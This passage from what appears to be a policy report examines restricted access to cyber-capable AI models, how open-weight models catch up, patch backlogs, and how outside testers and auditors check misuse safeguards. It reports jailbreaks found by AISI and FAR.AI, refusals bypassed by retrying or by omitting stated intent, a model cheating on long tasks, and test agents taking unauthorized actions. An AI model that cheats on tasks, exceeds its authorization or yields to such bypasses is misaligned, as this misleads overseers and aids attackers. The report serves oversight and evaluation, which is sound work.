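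Release dates can also mislead. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that American companies take months to release their models, while Chinese companies use that time to keep improving theirs. The gap between the companies' best internal models is therefore probably wider than the table suggests. Defenders don't benefit from that wider gap, though, because their head start begins only when they get access to a model.

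### Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview

All these figures are averages, and a single model can be well ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), published on June 11, combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month as Mythos Preview, was two or three months ahead.

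Skeptics had argued that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were about equal, and that nothing terrible had happened after GPT-5.5 came out. According to Epoch AI, the models looked about equal in some published comparisons because those used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and in others because both models scored near the maximum on the benchmarks used.

The benchmarks mostly measure how well a model exploits known flaws. Epoch AI had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at what defenders reported. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major software organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in model credits, so defenders may have found more because they searched more. The security startup AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognize several of the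 flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, and that the model's advantage was probably fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws mattered.

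If that is right, restricting access delayed attackers more in building exploits than in finding flaws. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 21 on ExploitBench, which tests exploit-building, while Mythos Preview scored 57.

A jump like this should also lengthen the wait before open-weight models catch up. Suppose Mythos Preview reached a level in April that the trend would have reached in November, and that open-weight models trail the trend by four to seven months. They would then match Mythos Preview between March and June 2027, 11 to 14 months after its release. If we use the ends of Epoch AI's interval, the wait could be 7 to 20 months. This extrapolation is crude, since an open-weight developer could also make a jump.

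An attacker doesn't need to match Mythos Preview at everything. In a report dated October 29, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the update. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each, less than seven months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview partly because of its Firefox exploits. The tests were different, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up overall, but it does show that restricted access held back one valuable kind of attack for less time than an average lag would suggest.

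### Why a ban does not reach a downloaded model

Once a model runs on someone else's machine, its provider can't stop misuse by banning an account. Z.ai, for example, can't see what a person does with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, and it can't withdraw the file, which other people may already have copied.

A copy of the model keeps any refusals trained into it, but they offer little protection. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a public jailbreak, but refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose. Users can also train the refusals away, though AISI didn't need to with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

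Running a large model takes expensive hardware, but users can rent it. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as U.S. AI* (2026) reports that, according to the security company Dream, attackers have already used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

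The developer of an open-weight model can only delay its release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, giving it first to selected security partners in controlled environments. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Open-source maintainers took about that long, on average, to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview. The US government's voluntary reviews may not help either, since they reportedly do not cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

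### How access widened

Anthropic opened access to its Mythos-class models in stages during 2026.

| Date | Who gained access | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations | Mythos Preview, for securing their software |
| June 2 | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | The same model, once they met the security requirements |
| June 9 | The public | Fable 5, with most cybersecurity work blocked |
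| August 21 | Business customers | Mythos 5 scans of their own code, without direct access to the model |
| September | The public | Fable 5.1, which would look for flaws in source code but not build exploits |
| October | Vetted individuals | Mythos 5.1, for defensive work |

The table slightly simplifies the order of events. Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks in June because of the government's export controls. According to Liu's *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Anthropic had already offered Mythos 5.1 to vetted individuals as well as organizations when it launched in September. The October tiers then set out what individuals could do with it.

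Meanwhile, limits on the newest models tightened. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI was delaying its Astra model because it had reached critical hacking ability in testing. Days later, OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refused far less but had a lower risk rating than Astra. The Daybreak tiers still follow this pattern, since Blue approval alone reduces refusals on several older models but not on the newest.

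OpenAI's program fits fairly well with a rule of loosening restrictions on old capabilities as they spread and restricting new ones, because its permissions depend on the model. Anthropic's program fits less well, because the company decides mainly by task. It keeps exploit-building restricted even on models that are several months old, while vetted individuals in its lowest tier can now use Mythos 5.2, its newest model, for defensive work. Anthropic also released Fable 5 in June, when by its own account nobody else had a comparable model, because it believed its classifiers had become good enough.

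The rule still makes sense as advice. In the earlier break-even example, a smaller share of the harm depends on the provider's model as similar tools spread, so unlocking becomes worthwhile. By September, the ability to find flaws in source code had spread widely, but the ability to build reliable exploits had spread much less. Anthropic's decision to let users find flaws but not build exploits is consistent with the rule.

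But a company applying the rule has to check who can use the capability. If GPT-5.5 can build a certain exploit but OpenAI's safeguards block the request, an attacker still doesn't have it. Companies that loosen their rules because a competitor's model scores equally well could gradually lead one another to give attackers something that none of them would have released first. An open-weight model that can build the exploit is much better evidence that the capability has spread. Even a widely available capability can be dangerous, though, if it lets attackers exploit a newly found flaw that, unlike Log4Shell, nobody has patched.

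### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software by May 22. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. By June, the 21 organizations that Epoch AI tracks were publishing more than 3.5 times as many serious flaws a month as in their record month before Mythos Preview. Large software companies usually publish a flaw once they have a fix, so the increase suggests that defenders were fixing many flaws as well as finding them.

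Anthropic did not publish how many of those 10,000 flaws the partners fixed. Its figures are more complete for open-source software, which it scans itself. The table compares the May results with the November update of the company's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
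| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between the two dates, the share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number of unpatched flaws tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day while receiving about 21 new reports a day. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even with no new reports.

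According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company removed many duplicates from its totals in November, so the May figures may be slightly inflated by comparison. Some of the flaws are minor, and maintainers may reasonably decide never to fix them. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without an announcement. Outsiders such as VulnCheck have counted fewer fixes than Anthropic reports, partly because the public ledger doesn't identify a flaw until its disclosure period ends.

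Work piled up at every stage. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the possible flaws by November, and confirmed 94% of those as real. Anthropic lacks the staff to report all the flaws it has confirmed, and some maintainers asked it to slow down. In May, Anthropic said serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that early average could include only flaws that maintainers had already patched, so it left out the slower ones.

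Companies fixed flaws in their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. Business customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Opus 4.7, a model anyone could buy. That is more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November in response to Anthropic's reports.

### The gap between a patch and an update

Attackers can work backward from a patch to the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw before users install the patch. Turning a flaw into an exploit used to require scarce expertise. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) describes tests on 21 patches for the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. Mythos Preview triggered the first flaw within 31 minutes. It built eight full exploits, the slowest in under six hours.

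Anthropic also tested 18 Firefox patches and got eight working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports a median delay of 19 days between when those fixes appeared and when a release delivered them to users. Firefox is close to the best case, since it downloads updates automatically. Companies take longer to patch other software, partly because they have to test each patch and may have to shut systems down to install it.

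As long as only vetted users have a model that can turn a patch into an exploit within hours, defenders can publish thousands of fixes fairly safely. Once attackers have one too, they may be able to exploit each flaw before users install the fix. GLM-5.3's results on Firefox suggest that attackers had such a model by October, when most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

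### Lasting advantage or postponed exposure

Anthropic hopes that Glasswing will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders." After his team fixed 271 flaws found by Mythos Preview, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

They argue that a program contains a limited number of flaws, and a fixed flaw stays fixed. Defenders can also check new code before they release it, while attackers have to wait until it is out. The curl result gives this some support, since Mythos Preview may have found so little because earlier tools had already caught most of the flaws a model of that kind could find. Good design can protect users from the flaws that remain. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that the models tried and failed to get around some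 of Firefox's layered defenses.

The opposing view is that restriction only delays the danger. Attackers will get a similar model anyway, most systems will still be unpatched, and the next model will find flaws that this one missed.

To see when each side is right, suppose a piece of software has 100 flaws that a new model can find, and attackers get the model either immediately or after six months. Exposure is the number of unfixed flaws, added up over every month attackers have the model.

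| Flaws fixed per month | Exposure with no head start | Exposure with six months' head start | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 550 | 100 | 82% |
| 2 | 2,550 | 1,980 | 22% |
| 0 | 100 every month | 100 every month, starting later | None after the delay |

The same head start helps a team far more if it fixes flaws quickly. If a team fixes nothing, restricting access only postpones its exposure. Mozilla, which has more than 100 developers working on fixes and delivers updates automatically, is near the top of the table. The open-source projects in Anthropic's figures are, on average, much closer to the bottom.

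The example covers only one model. If the next model can find another 100 flaws, defenders will need another head start. For defenders to stay ahead permanently, companies would have to keep giving them each new model first, and the lead over open-weight models would have to last. The government and the companies only partly control whether it does. In The Next Web's report, Papadatos, a critic of open releases, says hospitals can't adapt as fast as ransomware gangs, which can change their tactics in a week.

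The evidence so far supports Anthropic's hope when software has a well-staffed team and updates automatically, at least for the flaws that today's models can find. The evidence is much less encouraging for volunteer projects and equipment that people rarely update. More reviewers and faster updates would probably help those more than a few extra months of restricted access.

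## Who checks that the safeguards work

Most of the evidence on how well AI companies detect misuse and vet users comes from the companies themselves. Outsiders have tested some of the safeguards, mostly by trying to jailbreak a model. These tests can measure how hard it is to get a dangerous answer, but not how quickly a company notices misuse or how often it approves customers it should have rejected.

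### What government testers found

Britain's AISI and the US government's CAISI have had better access than most outsiders. Between May and August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, models with no guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitoring models. Anthropic let AISI and CAISI test its classifiers, and reports in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* that their findings helped it improve its protections.

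AISI has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, according to the British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the time its expert testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. In 2026, AISI made partial progress against Fable 5. It also found universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol that worked on long tasks, including finding flaws and developing exploits, according to Forkast.

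Anthropic summarized CAISI's favorable verdict on Fable 5's safeguards in only one sentence. It did not say how long the researchers tried to bypass the safeguards, which methods they used or how often they succeeded, so the verdict is hard to compare with AISI's results.

CAISI also tested ChatGPT Agent in July 2025, but OpenAI describes the test as a search for security vulnerabilities in the product. An attacker could use such a vulnerability against an honest user, which is a different problem from a user asking for help with an attack.

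These tests covered models, filters and monitoring systems. None of the published accounts describes testers examining live customer traffic, investigators' decisions to ban accounts, or applications for trusted access.

### What a jailbreak costs

Companies also pay outsiders to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic's first bounty for Fable 5 produced no universal jailbreak. The company then opened a program on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers submit possible cyber jailbreaks of the model for Anthropic to review. Researchers can see whether the model answers or blocks a request, but not whether anyone at Anthropic would later have noticed the account that sent it.

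For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI attacked four leading models under identical conditions and estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking each one for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed by more than a hundredfold. The attacks broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all of them, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either at an estimated cost below $14,000.

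That cost would deter a bored teenager, but a successful ransomware gang could easily afford it. Only the first person to find a jailbreak pays it, since anyone can copy a published one for free.

FAR.AI and AISI got different results on GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI may have had more time or better access, or the two may have tested different versions of the safeguards. A failure to find a jailbreak means little unless the testers report their effort, their access and the version they tested.

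### Reviews from inside OpenAI

METR's reviews mostly concern what models can do and whether they misbehave on their own. According to Forkast, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on long tasks and found that it cheated more often than any other public model tested with the same setup. That finding matters to a customer who leaves the model running overnight, but METR's test did not measure whether OpenAI can recognize a malicious customer.

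METR is also one of four organizations that OpenAI chose in November for the work described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, according to OpenAI, as quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for its results. It can sample versions of the model, records of the model's work and alerts from OpenAI's monitors. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run.

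The other assessors have similar limits. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would spend four months studying whether models try to subvert OpenAI's controls. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it would spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

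Apollo has negotiated useful publication rights. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because the finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

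OpenAI's chief executive promised evaluators the same access as employees, but researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the pilot falls far short of that. OpenAI was matching an earlier pledge by Anthropic, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight either. For misuse, the scope of these reviews is a bigger problem than the depth of access, because even employee-level access to a training run would not show whether Daybreak had approved a criminal.

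### Why testers need low-refusal models

Outside evaluators need low-refusal models for the same reasons the companies' own testers do. A model that refuses a task can appear unable to do it, and testers can measure what the safeguards add only by also testing the model without them.

An unprotected model also helps testers judge how serious a jailbreak is. A jailbroken model may give an answer that sounds alarming but leaves out the difficult steps. Testers can compare that answer with the unprotected model's to see how much dangerous help the jailbreak provided.

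OpenAI has let organizations that test for cyber and biological risks use models both with and without safeguards. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it also had experts try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and judge how much it would help a novice, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

Evaluators are also trusted users, and they can misuse their access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) points out that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. An honest evaluator can also lose control of the model, as AISI did when agents took unauthorized actions during its tests. In response to such incidents, OpenAI promised to review how it approves testers' requests for lowered safeguards and internet access.

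### Grading a tester's access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access so that companies and evaluators can at least describe an arrangement in the same terms.

| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information from the company | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read answers | Minimal | A minor update or a low-risk model |
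| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internals, such as activations or the probabilities of possible next words | Substantial | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the test |

A tester's level of access doesn't determine whether the model refuses requests. A black-box tester can use a helpful-only model, while someone who can see a model's activations may still be studying a version that refuses. A description of a test should therefore include both the level of access and the safeguards that were active.

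Outside evaluators' access before release can also range from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With so little time, an evaluator can run prepared tests but may not be able to investigate a surprising result.

More access creates more security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a RUSI paper supported by Google, identifies seven: model theft, reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering, safety bypasses, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work ends. It rates how severe each risk is for each of six types of access, from sending prompts to using the company's computing infrastructure.

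This lets a company grant access more precisely than by trusting or refusing an evaluator outright. For example, it might let a tester query an unprotected model for two weeks without exposing the weights. Hurel and colleagues also assign responsibility for each security measure to the company, the evaluator or both. Their ratings draw on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, so they are informed judgments rather than measured rates of leaks or theft.

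Both frameworks are designed mainly for testing models. Someone assessing a trusted-access program would also need application files, records of alerts, and the reasons for bans and approvals.

### A proposal for full audits

An audit could cover those records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine a company's safety and security practices as a whole. Misuse is one of the four risks they would cover. They would check whether the company's claims are true and whether its practices meet its own policies, the law and good industry practice.

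Audits would come in four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At AAL-4, they could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 the best of current practice and recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At AAL-2, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the organization more broadly. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

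A company's written procedures for handling misuse can look excellent even if nobody follows them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, acknowledges that document reviews show how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work under stress. An auditor would therefore have to test the monitoring team as well as read its written procedures.

SecureBio's retests showed that a model's refusal rate can change within weeks, so audit results would also need conditions under which they expire. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues propose combining periodic audits with automated checks and new reviews after major releases or incidents.

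A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. The proposal would counter this with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and AI companies, and a body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Some contributors work for organizations that already assess AI companies and could benefit from a larger market for audits, but this doesn't make the safeguards against lenient auditors less necessary.

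### The White House Accord's auditors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have already promised to hire outside auditors. They signed the White House Accord in September, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight described in Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On December 3, the White House announced the first deadlines:

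- **By December 31, 2026**, each company will form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- **By January 31, 2027**, it will have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

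It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine misuse by customers. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways." That wording fits incidents like the Hugging Face break-in but does not clearly cover a customer who deliberately uses a low-refusal model to attack someone. An auditor could interpret "model safety" to include both, or interpret it narrowly and never review customers' applications for access.

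People in the audit business want rules for auditors too. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the Accord has a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) warns that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Both articles come from people whose firms sell audits, but the incentive they describe is real, because an auditor who asks for less evidence can charge less and annoy the client less.

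### What the law requires

Some rules already require reports that touch on misuse safeguards. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories report to the EU's AI Office on the risks of their most advanced models and how they address those risks, and they also report serious incidents. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not explain what this means in practice, as Charnock and colleagues complain.

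California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model, and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law defines these incidents so narrowly that most of the misuse in companies' threat reports would not qualify. Neither set of rules requires developers to report standard figures on how much misuse they caught, how much they missed, and how often they wrongly granted access.

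### What an assessor would need to measure

The hardest figure to obtain is the share of misuse that a company misses. Checking a random sample of conversations would hardly help, because misuse is so rare. Suppose the detector missed half of the 100 malicious conversations among 10 million in the earlier example. A random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them.

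An assessor could instead plant test cases. With the company's permission, testers would open ordinary accounts and carry out realistic but harmless imitations of misuse, without warning the monitoring team. Some testers would spread an imitation attack over several weeks or accounts. If the team caught 59 out of 59 test cases, the assessor could be 95% confident that it catches more than 95% of cases like these. The result would not apply to methods the testers had not thought of.

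The same approach could test vetting. Assessors could apply as fake companies and with borrowed identities, alongside real small firms that deserve approval. The earlier break-even example assumed that vetting turns away 99% of malicious applicants. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take 299 fake applications, all refused. Few assessors could create that many convincing fake companies, so an AI company should be very cautious about claiming 99%.

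| Measure | How to interpret it | What companies publish |
|---|---|---|
| Planted misuse caught | Separate simple attacks from disguised ones and from those spread over many sessions | Google and Anthropic have published laboratory results for some detectors |
| Time from first misuse to ban | Include planted accounts that the company never bans | Threat reports give dates for some individual cases |
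| False positives | Count blocked requests and banned users separately, by field of work | Anthropic has published the share of sessions that trigger safeguards, relative reductions in blocking, and totals for bans and appeals |
| Applications refused | Estimate how many honest applicants the company turned away | Anthropic's program rules give target decision times, but neither its rules nor OpenAI's give refusal counts |
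| Access revoked | Give the reason, the tier and the number of approved users | Both companies publish grounds for removal, but their program rules give no counts |
| Incidents among approved users | Separate deliberate misuse, stolen access and models acting outside their instructions | Anthropic has reported stolen business credentials, without a number or the share in its access programs |

Some of these figures are misleading on their own. If a company bans six of ten planted accounts after two days and never notices the other four, its average time to a ban is two days. The share of planted accounts banned within a day, a week and a month would also reflect the accounts it missed. A company that revokes no access may have no customers who misuse it, or may not be looking for misuse. Planted cases help show which is true.

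Bug bounties could provide some of this evidence cheaply. When a researcher submits a jailbreak that got past the classifier, the company could check whether its monitoring, a later safeguard, had already flagged the account. Criminals may behave differently from these researchers, so the results may not fully apply to them.

### Reasons for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. An attacker who knows a classifier's exact threshold can practice staying below it, and one who knows which signs link two accounts can avoid them. Testers can also expose a new way around the safeguards before the company has blocked it. OpenAI requires outside assessors to sign confidentiality agreements and reviews their publications for accuracy and confidential information. It offers to pay them, but payment never depends on the results.

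But the same review gives the company a say over criticism of its product. OpenAI's sample contract treats outputs from an unreleased model as confidential, so a tester who finds a serious weakness before launch needs written approval to publish it. Apollo's right to explain what it had to leave out is a good compromise, because it lets readers tell when a reassuring conclusion rests on evidence they cannot see.

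Overall detection rates need much less secrecy than detection rules. Knowing that a company catches 70% of planted campaigns may encourage some attackers or lead them to a provider with weaker safeguards, but it does not show them how to avoid detection. Google has already published how often one of its detectors missed attacks. A company could give regulators the full results immediately and delay publication until it had fixed the worst weaknesses. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose a redacted report for the public and a complete one for the board and, in some cases, regulators.

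Customer privacy is a strong reason to keep auditors away from real conversations, especially those of banks, hospitals and law firms, but a weak reason to withhold the number of rejected applications. If a tier has only a few members, a company could publish a range instead of an exact number so that nobody can identify a customer who lost access.

Planted accounts avoid most of the privacy problem because the conversations belong to the assessor. The assessor could also use them to test the new systems that keep records in customers' own storage. This would require a few cooperating customers to run the planted attacks from inside their organizations. The assessor could then see whether the alert arrived, who received it and whether anyone acted on it.
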